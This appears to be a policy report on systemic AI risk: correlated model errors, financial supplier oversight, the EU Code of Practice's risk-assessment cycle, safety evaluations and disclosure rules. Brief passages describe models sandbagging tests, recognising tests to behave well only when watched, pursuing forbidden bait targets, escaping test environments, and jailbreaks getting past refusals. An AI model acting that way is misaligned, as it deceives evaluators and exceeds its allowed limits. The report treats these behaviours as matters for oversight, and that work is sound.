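Models from the same company shared more errors, but higher accuracy had a larger effect. On Helm, the study's regression predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions both got wrong. Coming from the same company added only about two percentage points. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer almost every time both erred, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

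These figures probably overstate the danger somewhat. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so two models can choose the same one without having any common origin. More accurate models can also share most of their errors and still rarely fail together, because they make fewer errors. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-4o mini, are now well behind the frontier, but the link between accuracy and shared errors gives little reason to expect today's best models to err more independently.

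Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 jobs, and used the ratings to simulate hiring. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If all firms used the same model for the same job, they would interview the same quarter and exclude the other 75%. If 20 firms chose independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview. When the firms used a variety of models, about 20% still got no interview.

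Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. Even so, applying more widely helped less when firms shared a model. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job if the firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they all used the same model.

Monoculture had one benefit in the simulation, because applicants who did well with the shared model received several offers and could take the job they liked best. Firms did worst when they all shared one model and best when each used a recent, accurate model, even though the errors of those models were more similar than the errors of randomly selected models. A rule requiring firms to use different models could therefore harm them if it pushed some towards clearly worse ones.

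### Similar models reacting alike

Models can cause trouble together even when each one's advice is reasonable on its own. Suppose ten banks use models from several providers to manage their investments. A bad report about a large company appears, and every model recommends selling the company's bonds. This would be sensible advice for a single bank, but the price collapses because all ten banks sell within a minute.

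A small experiment shows this kind of bunching. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine AI agents saw the same record and chose which resource to request. Groups using a model called Sol completed an average of 6.00 jobs out of a possible eight. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent in a group received a different number in its instructions, and fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number.

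Giving agents different numbers barely changed their overall preference. Across all the Sol groups, 158 of 216 requests went to one option when agents had different numbers, compared with 160 when they had a common one. But the different numbers did change how the requests were spread among groups. Nine groups completed all eight jobs with different numbers, and none did with a common number. The fix did not work for agents running on the model Haiku, which chose the same option in every condition.

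These were copies of one model in a simple task, so the results can't show how banks' models would behave in a crisis. But supervisors could use this method to give each of the systems that banks actually use the same imaginary news and compare the responses. That would reveal similar reactions even where a map showed ten different suppliers.

### Financial rules on critical suppliers

Finance has the most developed rules on shared suppliers. The Financial Stability Board coordinates and advises national authorities, but it can't compel a company to do anything. In its 2025 report, the Board proposes indicators for monitoring AI adoption, but it also finds third-party dependence and market correlations particularly hard to monitor because data are scarce and AI systems lack transparency.

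The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, gives supervisors better data and some direct powers. It requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. European supervisors started with these registers when choosing which suppliers to oversee, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the list also includes data centres, network companies and makers of specialised financial technology.

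Under DORA, a lead overseer can request information from a critical supplier, inspect it and recommend changes. It can fine a supplier that refuses to cooperate with an inquiry, but its recommendations are not binding. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using the supplier. If most banks rely on the supplier's model, such an order could cause the simultaneous interruption the law is meant to prevent, so the threat may not be very credible. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) adds that the overseers' control over American cloud companies may be limited even where the list of critical suppliers includes their EU subsidiaries.

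DORA doesn't yet cover specialist model developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Business Quarter reports that officials at a conference on 2 December 2026 indicated that such companies were likely to meet the criteria for designation in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had shown interest in joining. There is no timetable for designating them. More than a year before the conference, Beau (2025), a deputy governor of the Banque de France, had named dependence on major model providers as a risk to financial stability.

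The United Kingdom has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury selects the suppliers, and the Bank of England and two other regulators oversee them. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* names the first four as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Five more followed in November 2026, including BlackRock and Bloomberg. The government expects the total to remain small, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026).

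None of the nine is a specialist model developer. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. With less than a month left, the Treasury has designated cloud companies but not the AI labs.

Overseeing cloud companies covers part of the problem, because banks can use many models through them. But UK oversight applies only to the supplier services that matter to the whole financial system. A lab may also change how its model answers, or retire it, while the cloud company's servers keep running normally, in which case supervisors need to question the lab.

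The London outage in October 2026 came three months after UK regulators began overseeing Google Cloud. Supervisors can't prevent every power failure, so a fairer test of the regime is whether the banks kept their most important services running and recovered quickly.

Designating model providers would be worthwhile because DORA's criteria are based on how important a supplier is and whether alternatives exist, not on how advanced its technology is. They could therefore cover a mediocre model that most banks use to screen payments, which the AI Act's systemic-risk rules may miss. DORA and the UK regime cover only finance, so they would still leave out a hospital or tax office that relies on the same model.

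### Does diversity help?

The obvious remedy for shared dependence is to use more than one supplier. This works best against outages, provided the suppliers are separate. Suppose a bank's main model and its backup are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are down at the same time 0.01% of the time. If half of each model's downtime comes from a cloud they share, that rises to about 0.5%, or about 50 times as much.

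Form3, a payments company that the UK Treasury designated in November, runs its services on several clouds at once. This protects it if one cloud fails, but a faulty update that its engineers installed on all of them could still stop all its services. Installing updates on one cloud at a time would reduce that risk.

Diversity is a weaker remedy for shared flaws. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, the share of applicants whom every firm excluded fell from 75% to about 20% when firms used a variety of models, still far above the 0.3% when firms chose independently. Using a second model to check the first has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging another model's answers often accepted a wrong one because it would have given the same answer. A bank should therefore choose a backup model by testing both models on its own past cases and counting the errors they share,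 which is much more informative than comparing brand names.

Splitting work among separate agents can also create new problems. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent that served every user with a team in which each user had their own agent. They ran 77 scenarios in four settings, each with a shared resource: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, and a queue for software changes. Teams did worse on average in all four settings.

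With the shared computing budget, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while a team achieved 30% when its members could exchange messages and 7% when they could not. Many agents never acted, and as teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four members to sixteen, the share that did fell from 66% to 10%. In group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured one user's specific request about twice as often as teams did, partly because a team member could place the order before reading the message containing the request.

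Paliskara and colleagues compared results for one model at a time, so their study tests the effect of using separate agents, not different models. It is evidence that dividing a job among agents worsens the results, but not that ten banks would be worse off with ten different models. Banks also don't usually need to reach a joint decision, as the agents did when they had to agree on one restaurant order.

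Even if the single Opus 5 agent broke down completely on 1% of nights, it would average about 63% of the best possible result, more than twice the team's score. Separate agents can still make sense if one night without any service does much more harm than slightly poorer service every night, as it might for payments or emergency care.

Better design can also improve how teams of agents perform. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. For group orders, it helped to block checkout until an agent had read its messages. Adding a lead agent helped the team use its computing budget better, but if every other agent waits for the leader, its failure can stop them all.

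For the few functions that can't stop, the safest backup may be fixed rules and trained staff rather than another language model. A bank, for example, could keep a simple set of rules for screening payments and enough trained staff to review the doubtful ones. This would be slower and would probably block more legitimate transfers, but it wouldn't depend on the same provider or training data as the model it replaced. The bank would have to practise the switch regularly to know that it still worked.

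## Assessing a model and deciding whether its risk is acceptable

A model's provider decides whether to release it. A provider that signs the European Commission's Code of Practice must analyse each systemic risk it has identified, compare the result with criteria it set beforehand, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. It must complete this process at least once before release, and again if something later undermines its reasons for accepting the risk.

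### One model through the full cycle

Suppose a provider has trained a model that is good at finding flaws in software. One of the provider's scenarios for cyber offence is the hospital attack described earlier, in which criminals use the model to break into a scheduling program and lock the records of 300 hospitals.

The provider takes its risk tier from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers that want to follow the Code. A model reaches this tier when it has a 50% success rate on hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The provider also accepts at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, a limit that METR cites as an example. All the other numbers in this example are invented.

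The provider starts with information that does not depend on its model, such as incident databases, expert interviews and the abilities of rival models. From this it estimates that 20 criminal groups a year would attempt such an attack, and that a group with a working exploit would get past the hospitals' defences 3% of the time.

Next, testers evaluate the model on 40 new eight-hour challenges, and it solves nine. They then find that a software bug was cutting long attempts short. After they fix it and give the model better tools, it solves 15, or 37.5%. With only 40 challenges, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be above 50%. The Code also requires open-ended testing, in which testers look for abilities that nobody thought to list.

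The provider then models the pathway to harm. A group has to get the model's help without being blocked, the model has to produce a working exploit, and the attack has to get past the hospitals' defences:

chance that one group succeeds = chance of getting help × chance of a working exploit × chance of beating the defences

Based on tests on similar programs, the provider estimates a 25% chance of a working exploit. Without safeguards, every group gets help, so each has a 1 × 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.75% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one of 20 groups succeeds in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.0075)^20, or about 14%. The provider estimates the damage at €300 million. Under the Code, providers may give estimates like these or a simple rating such as "moderate" or "critical".

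The comparison with the tier must include a safety margin for improvements in the model after the assessment, abilities the tests missed, and safeguards that fail. This provider's Framework therefore treats a model as having reached the tier at a success rate of 30% rather than 50%, allowing 15 points for statistical error and five for later improvements. At 37.5%, the model counts as having reached the tier.

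The provider can't release the model yet, because the yearly risk is above 10% and the tier requires safeguards. METR's template lists filters, monitoring for misuse, training the model to refuse harmful requests, and identity checks for anyone who wants the advanced hacking functions. The provider adds these and repeats the cycle. Testers posing as criminals now get the help they want in 10% of attempts. To be cautious, the provider assumes real criminals would succeed three times as often.

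| | No safeguards | With safeguards | With safeguards and a margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a group gets help | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of a working exploit | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Chance of beating the defences | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Chance of at least one successful attack a year | 14% | 1.5% | 4.4% |

If the other risks are also acceptable, the provider can release the model. If the figure had stayed above 10%, the provider would have had to hold the model back, restrict it, or improve the safeguards and try again. For a model already on the market, the Code's options include withdrawal and recall.

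The weakest input is the number of groups that try. If 200 tried instead of 20, the yearly risk with safeguards would be back at 14%, even without the margin. Testers cannot learn how many groups will try by testing the model, but they can measure its capabilities, which is a good reason for the Code to define tiers mainly by capability.

The five points for later improvements may also be too few. According to Axios's *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. These were separate releases, but the Commission treats releases from the same pre-training run as one model, so a margin may have to cover jumps like this. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far, which gives them time to prepare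 safeguards.

### What makes a test sound

In the full cycle, the Code requires model evaluations to be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test itself. The software bug in the example made the result invalid in this sense, as would challenges whose solutions were in the training data. External validity means the result is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. For example, a model that can break into an undefended practice network may fail against a hospital whose staff are watching for intruders. An evaluation is reproducible if another team can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

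The jump from nine solved challenges to 15 shows the importance of elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability. Testers must match the skill of the attackers in the scenario and the tools that customers are likely to give the model. They must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because a model trained to refuse hacking requests could score zero even if it is able to hack.

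OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its Framework under the Code, treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. This is sensible because customers and criminals will have months to find better elicitation methods.

Testers need relevant expertise and enough computing power and time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum. A provider can justify a shorter period for a familiar test, but would need strong reasons to allow only three days for a new one.

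External evaluators must also test the model, unless it qualifies for a shortcut described below or the provider searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. In the second case, the provider must count the missing external test as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could become important if hundreds of models cross the compute threshold and their providers compete for the same few evaluators.

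The provider may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions and results without their permission. Otherwise it could train the next model on them, and the test would lose its value.

### The shortcut for similar models

A provider can do less work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. It makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk. The new model must meet three conditions:

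- The provider foresees no materially different way for the risk to occur.
- The new model scores no higher on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The provider may disregard small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- The provider knows of no other difference that could materially raise the risk.

A model that meets these conditions does not need external evaluators for that risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

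The shortcut partly addresses the concern about small developers, because a model well behind the frontier shouldn't need the same scrutiny as the best one. But the provider must know the reference model well, so if it didn't develop that model itself, it needs access to the parameters and everything else required for a full assessment. A new company probably can't use a rival's closed model as its reference, so the shortcut mainly helps companies that already have an approved model.

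The criteria for reference models also have a weakness. A reference model normally has to pass the full assessment, but any model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can qualify without it, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Such grounds may be missing only because nobody tested the model carefully. This weakness will matter less over time, since an old model can serve as a reference only for new models that score no higher.

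### What tests can miss

A model's score can depend heavily on how testers phrase a request. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) present the Systemic Risk Index, which combines 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. They grouped the items under the Code's four specified risks and tested 18 models. Higher scores on the index mean safer behaviour.

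Each model received every item in its original form and in five altered forms. Four changed the wording, tone or framing, or added a request to reconsider the answer. The fifth placed the request in an invented work situation, with instructions and background documents. Emmerson and colleagues left the original items out of the final scores because they might have been in the models' training data.

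Each model received both an average score and a worst-case score, which counts only the least safe answer to each item. The worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower than the averages. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had almost the same average, about 72, but their worst-case scores were 50 and 36. A provider that looked only at averages would have considered them about equally safe.

Chance alone explains part of the fall. If a model answers safely 90% of the time at random, whatever the phrasing, it will answer all five versions safely only 59% of the time (0.9^5). The fall therefore doesn't prove that some phrasings are especially effective. For misuse, though, the worst case is often the more relevant figure, because an attacker can also ask five times.

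The invented work situations lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 72 on the original items to 52 and raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 86 to 91. A plain list of harmful questions can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it would be at work.

The index mainly measures whether a model will help with something harmful, not how capable that help would be. Users can add capability with this formula:

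score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is a measure of general capability, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. A careful, capable model might have s = 80 and c = 60, and a careless, weak one s = 50 and c = 20. With w = 0, they score 80 and 50, so the careful one looks safer. With w = 0.5, they score 57 and 63, and the order reverses. Neither weight is correct in general, which is a good reason not to use a single safety score to decide on a release.

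The method has other limits. A human rater compared 96 altered requests with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of the manipulation requests did. In a survey of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 felt they understood what the scores meant, but only 10 felt they understood what the scores did not represent.

Capability tests have different problems, including contamination, which occurs when test material is in a model's training data. OpenAI's model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company was concerned about contamination, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two previously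 unknown flaws. Experts then directed it at a well-defended browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

The experts' work was probably the most informative part, because it came closest to a real attack. It is also the hardest to repeat or compare across companies. METR warns that benchmark scores don't translate clearly into a capacity for real-world harm.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. After the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while agents were running a hacking evaluation, OpenAI built a test with forbidden targets as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after them in 56% of attempts, and Astra never did. Astra's result is reassuring if it was respecting the limits, but less so if it had recognised the bait.

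METR's template describes a scenario in which a model learns to recognise tests and refuses harmful requests during them, but complies with such requests elsewhere. The same score can therefore result from better behaviour or from better test recognition. More realistic tests and checks of the model's reasoning can help evaluators tell which, but the reasoning may not show that the model has recognised a test.

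### Safeguards

The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering training data, training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its inputs and outputs, and giving access to vetted users first. The provider must test its safeguards against people trying to get around them.

Astra's refusal rate shows why a provider needs several layers of safeguards. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers to detect misuse and sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky.

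These layers also affect legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards may block work unrelated to cybersecurity. A hospital's security team could also lose time on an urgent repair because its requests resemble an attack.

Filters and account checks don't work for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. The developer has to change the model itself, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data. METR's template lists this measure under chemical and biological risks, but not under cyber offence.

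One possible reason is that hacking draws on general programming skills, which a developer would want to keep, while the dangerous parts of biology are more specialised. The template rules out publishing the parameters of a model that reaches its tier for chemical and biological weapons, even if the developer has filtered the data.

Direct evidence on which safeguards reduce systemic risk is scarce, so *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures. They rated how well each would reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, CBRN and other public safety risks, and discrimination. The table gives the lowest and highest share who agreed that a measure would be effective.

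| Measure | Agreement across the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| External audit before release | 62–87% |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
| Limits on intolerable risk, set by a third party | 51–78% |

At least 91% of the experts considered each measure technically feasible. The measures they most often thought infeasible were identity checks on users (9%) and "unlearning" techniques that remove a dangerous ability from a trained model (8%).

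The survey asked experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator supervised it. Few real measures meet all three conditions, so the results probably overstate how well the measures would work in practice. The survey also did not ask whether the benefits would justify the costs.

Uuk and colleagues invited 303 people, and a quarter completed the survey. Only 7.9% of respondents, about six people, worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of those invited. The ranking is still a useful record of what specialists favoured in 2024. They ranked outside scrutiny and information sharing above most technical fixes, which fits later evidence that individual technical safeguards sometimes fail.

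Safeguards on a model's answers don't help if someone steals the model, so signatories must set a Security Goal that names the attackers they intend to keep out. It must cover insiders and, at a minimum, outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must also cover any other attackers the provider expects, such as a foreign intelligence service. Required measures include encrypting the model's parameters, limiting who can reach them, checking the backgrounds of staff with access, and isolating the model so that it can't copy itself elsewhere.

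A model is exempt from these security duties if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing it. But the best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed ones, so the duties may soon lapse for all but the newest models. The Code also doesn't explain how to compare models with different strengths, even though a model that is weaker overall but better at hacking would still be worth stealing.

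### Comparing providers' tiers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines three tiers for cyber offence:

- Tier 1: the model offers no more than public sources do, or gives practical help with known methods of attack.
- Tier 2: the model removes obstacles that stop small groups from attacking at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.
- Tier 3: with suitable tools, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

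The Code requires tiers to be measurable. METR's tier is easy to measure because testers can count solved challenges, but eight-hour challenges may be a poor guide to real attacks. OpenAI's tiers describe the danger more directly, but testers have to decide what counts as "many" systems or a "reasonably hardened" target. A provider could combine the two approaches by using a numerical test as an early warning and expert judgement for the final decision.

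OpenAI has no such table for harmful manipulation and calls its approach to that risk "exploratory". METR's template leaves the same tier blank. The Code lets a provider use other criteria when tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four specified risks, which include manipulation. The version of the Framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more detail than the public summary. If it doesn't, OpenAI seems to fall short of the Code on this point, although the gap in METR's template suggests that OpenAI is not the only one having difficulty.

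OpenAI also has an older policy of its own, the *Preparedness Framework*. It requires a model that reaches the "High" level to have sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" to have them during development as well. The Critical level for cybersecurity is almost identical to Tier 3.

Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and that it was already tightening security. By acting before it had proof, OpenAI applied a safety margin in practice. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, but that the new safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. It released the model that month and limited the most advanced hacking functions to a smaller group of users.

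Astra also exposed a gap in the tiers. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, and Tier 3 is OpenAI's highest for cyber offence. Unless OpenAI adds a fourth tier, its Framework can't specify in advance what a model even better at hacking would require.

Anthropic has moved away from a fixed link between capability levels and safeguards. Under its May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could deploy a model that was far enough below the capability thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold and had the required safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's promise in the original policy to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

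Anthropic substantially rewrote its policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is organised around a safety roadmap, regular Risk Reports and external review of those reports. This approach can include more kinds of evidence than a threshold can, but makes it harder for outsiders to tell when Anthropic would have to stop.

### Who decides what is acceptable?

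Providers choose their own acceptance criteria, even though other people bear most of the risk. In the hospital example, a yearly risk of 4.4% was acceptable because the provider had chosen a limit of 10%. With a limit of 1%, the same evidence would have blocked the release. A company losing customers to a rival has an incentive to choose the higher limit.

The combined risk from all providers can also be too high even if each stays within its own limit. If ten providers each accepted a 10% yearly risk of a major attack, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one attack in a year would be 65%. The Code requires each provider to consider the overall risk from its own model, but no one is required to assess the combined risk across providers.

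CSET defends the Code because it requires providers to define their criteria in advance, so a company can't quietly relax its standards when a profitable model turns out to be dangerous. This improves on earlier practice. CSET notes that recent assessments had found that acceptable levels of risk were almost never defined. The Code also requires the provider to justify its criteria, and to send the AI Office its Framework and any changes within five business days of confirming them.

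A provider can change criteria that it set in advance. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic's rewrite of that policy broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic (2026) says the new version is meant to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. According to its log of changes, Anthropic has since given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

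Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI, too, began revising its main policy as Astra neared the top level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the revision as a broader set of safeguards. OpenAI still applied the existing Critical threshold to Astra and delayed parts of the model's development and release, at considerable cost. Published criteria therefore seem to have some force even when the company that wrote them can change them.

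The arrangement would be stronger if someone other than the provider set the limits. In Uuk and colleagues' survey, 51–78% of experts agreed that limits on intolerable risk would work, but they were rating limits set by someone else, so their answers don't support limits that providers set for themselves. A regulator would be just as uncertain about how many criminals will try an attack, but it could apply one limit to every provider and consider the total risk, which no single company has much reason to do. The AI Office could start by comparing the Frameworks it receives and asking the provider with the loosest criteria to justify them.

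## Deciding what providers must disclose, and to whom

Providers that sign the Code of Practice must send their Frameworks to the AI Office, which can then compare their acceptance criteria. Everyone else sees much less. A company that builds hospital software on a model and a researcher who doubts a test result need different information, and some of what a regulator needs would be dangerous to publish.

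### Principles for useful disclosure

Several proposals borrow from financial reporting. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) list five principles for AI companies: comparability, consistency, timeliness, clarity and accuracy. They argue that a company should first work out who will read a report and what that reader has to decide. An investor may want to know who on the board is responsible for AI risk, but would learn little from benchmark scores that a researcher could use. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that is drafting disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope consults for it.

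*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) also calls for comparable, timely disclosures with more detail than companies give now. Its proposed reporting duty would depend on AI's effects on a company's operations, customers or finances, not on technical thresholds. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) says readers should be able to tell which claims an independent auditor has checked, when, and with what result.

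The European Commission's safety chapter of the Code adds proportionality, so riskier models call for more detailed reports. It also lets providers leave details out of public versions if publishing them would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Microsoft's safety framework contains a similar reservation. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company promises to publish its evaluations and each model's risk classification, but to take care to limit "information hazards", meaning true information that could help someone do harm.

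It is hard to make a report both easy to check and safe to publish. If a provider publishes the exact prompts that got past its safeguards, other researchers can repeat the test, but criminals can use the prompts too. The EU's solution is to give different audiences different versions of the report.

### What each audience receives in the EU

Article 53 of the AI Act requires documentation for general-purpose models. For systemic-risk models, Commitment 7 of the Code's safety chapter also requires a Model Report, which covers one model's risks and safeguards. Commitment 10 adds further records and public summaries for these models.

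| Audience | What it receives | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Technical documentation, including how the provider trained and tested the model | On request |
| AI Office | The unredacted Framework | Within five business days of the provider confirming it |
| AI Office | The unredacted Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the provider sends an interim report |
| Downstream providers | Documentation of the model's capabilities, limitations and technical requirements | Within 14 days of a request, under the Code |
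| Public | A summary of the content used for training | By release |
| Public | Summaries of the Framework and Model Report | Only if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk |

The AI Office's copies may contain redactions only where national security law requires them. The provider of a model without systemic risk must keep its evaluation results up to date but, as *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) points out, hands them over only when an authority asks.

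Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, describes how the documentation for downstream providers should work. A company that builds a diagnostic tool, for example, uses the model's documentation to assess its product's risks, then writes instructions for the hospitals that buy the tool. Information missing from the model's documentation is therefore likely to be missing from the risk assessment and the instructions too.

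The Code's standard documentation form covers the model's licence, size, intended uses, training method, datasets, and use of energy and computing power, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Article 53 requires model providers to give downstream providers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. But the Act's minimum list of this information, in Annex XII, doesn't include safety test results. A downstream provider that makes a recruitment tool may therefore have to negotiate for results on bias or run its own tests.

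The training-data summary mainly helps copyright holders. Under the Commission's July 2025 template, providers list the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most scraped content, normally the top 10%. A large newspaper can probably find its domain there, but a novelist can't check for a particular book. Providers of free and open-source models must also publish this summary, although they are exempt from some other duties.

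The public's right to the safety summaries is much weaker. The provider judges, at least at first, whether publication is "necessary", and it need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer compared with an earlier one. The Code also doesn't require the provider to tell readers what kinds of detail it has left out.

### What a Model Report contains

The provider in the earlier hospital example wants to release a model that solved 15 of 40 hacking challenges. With safeguards and a safety margin, it estimated a 4.4% yearly risk of a successful attack, below its limit of 10%. Its Model Report would include:

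- a description of the model, its versions and expected uses, the principles it should follow, the topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user writes anything);
- a detailed argument that the 4.4% risk is acceptable, including the safety margins and who made the decision;
- the conditions under which that argument would fail, such as a rise in the number of criminal groups from 20 to 200;
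- all test results relevant to the risk, how testers drew out the model's abilities, and how the risk differs with and without safeguards;
- the safeguards and their limitations, and the attackers that its security measures should keep out;
- available reports from external evaluators, or the reasons why none took part;
- plans for developing the model over the next six months, and any discovery that could change the risks more widely, such as a much more efficient design.

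Providers should have to report all relevant results because choosing which ones to report can change the conclusion. Suppose a provider ran five sets of 40 challenges and the model's true success rate was 37.5%. By chance alone, the lowest of the five results would average about 29%. This is just under the 30% threshold for the risk tier in the provider's Framework, so a report containing only the lowest result could make the extra safeguards look unnecessary.

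The provider must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the scores for itself. But if the model tried to escape its test environment in one of 40 attempts, five random samples would have only a one-in-eight chance of including that attempt. The Code partly deals with this by requiring the provider to add any attempt that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for more samples.

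### When the report is due

The AI Office should have the full report by the day of release. A provider may take up to 15 business days longer if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it promptly sends an interim report. For a model released on Monday 1 February 2027, the full report could arrive as late as 22 February. The interim report must include the argument for release and any wider changes in risk, but it can leave out the test results. The public could therefore be using the model for three weeks before the Office has the evidence to check the provider's argument that it is safe.

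A provider must update the report when something materially undermines its argument for accepting the risk. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, such as new tools, the provider must finish the update before customers get the changed version. For other causes, such as an attack involving a similar model, it has a "reasonable amount of time".

The provider must also update the report for each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, the provider will release a more capable one within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. Smaller companies may give less detail in all these reports. The provider must keep its supporting documentation for at least ten years after the model's release.

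### Publication in California and New York

California's approach is almost the reverse of the EU's, because most of the information goes to the public. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires every developer of a frontier model to publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model. The basic report is short and gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company.

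Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set risk thresholds, apply safeguards and protect unreleased models from theft. If they materially change the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons.

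In California, a developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But it generally has to describe what kind of information it redacted and why, and it must keep the unredacted version for five years. These requirements make the redactions somewhat easier to question than gaps in a summary published under the Code.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Polk, a law firm, all developers of frontier models must publish transparency reports, and the large ones must also publish and follow a framework. The governor signed amendments in March 2026 that brought the law closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments also gave New York's financial regulator broad powers to write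 rules, so the two states' requirements could still diverge.

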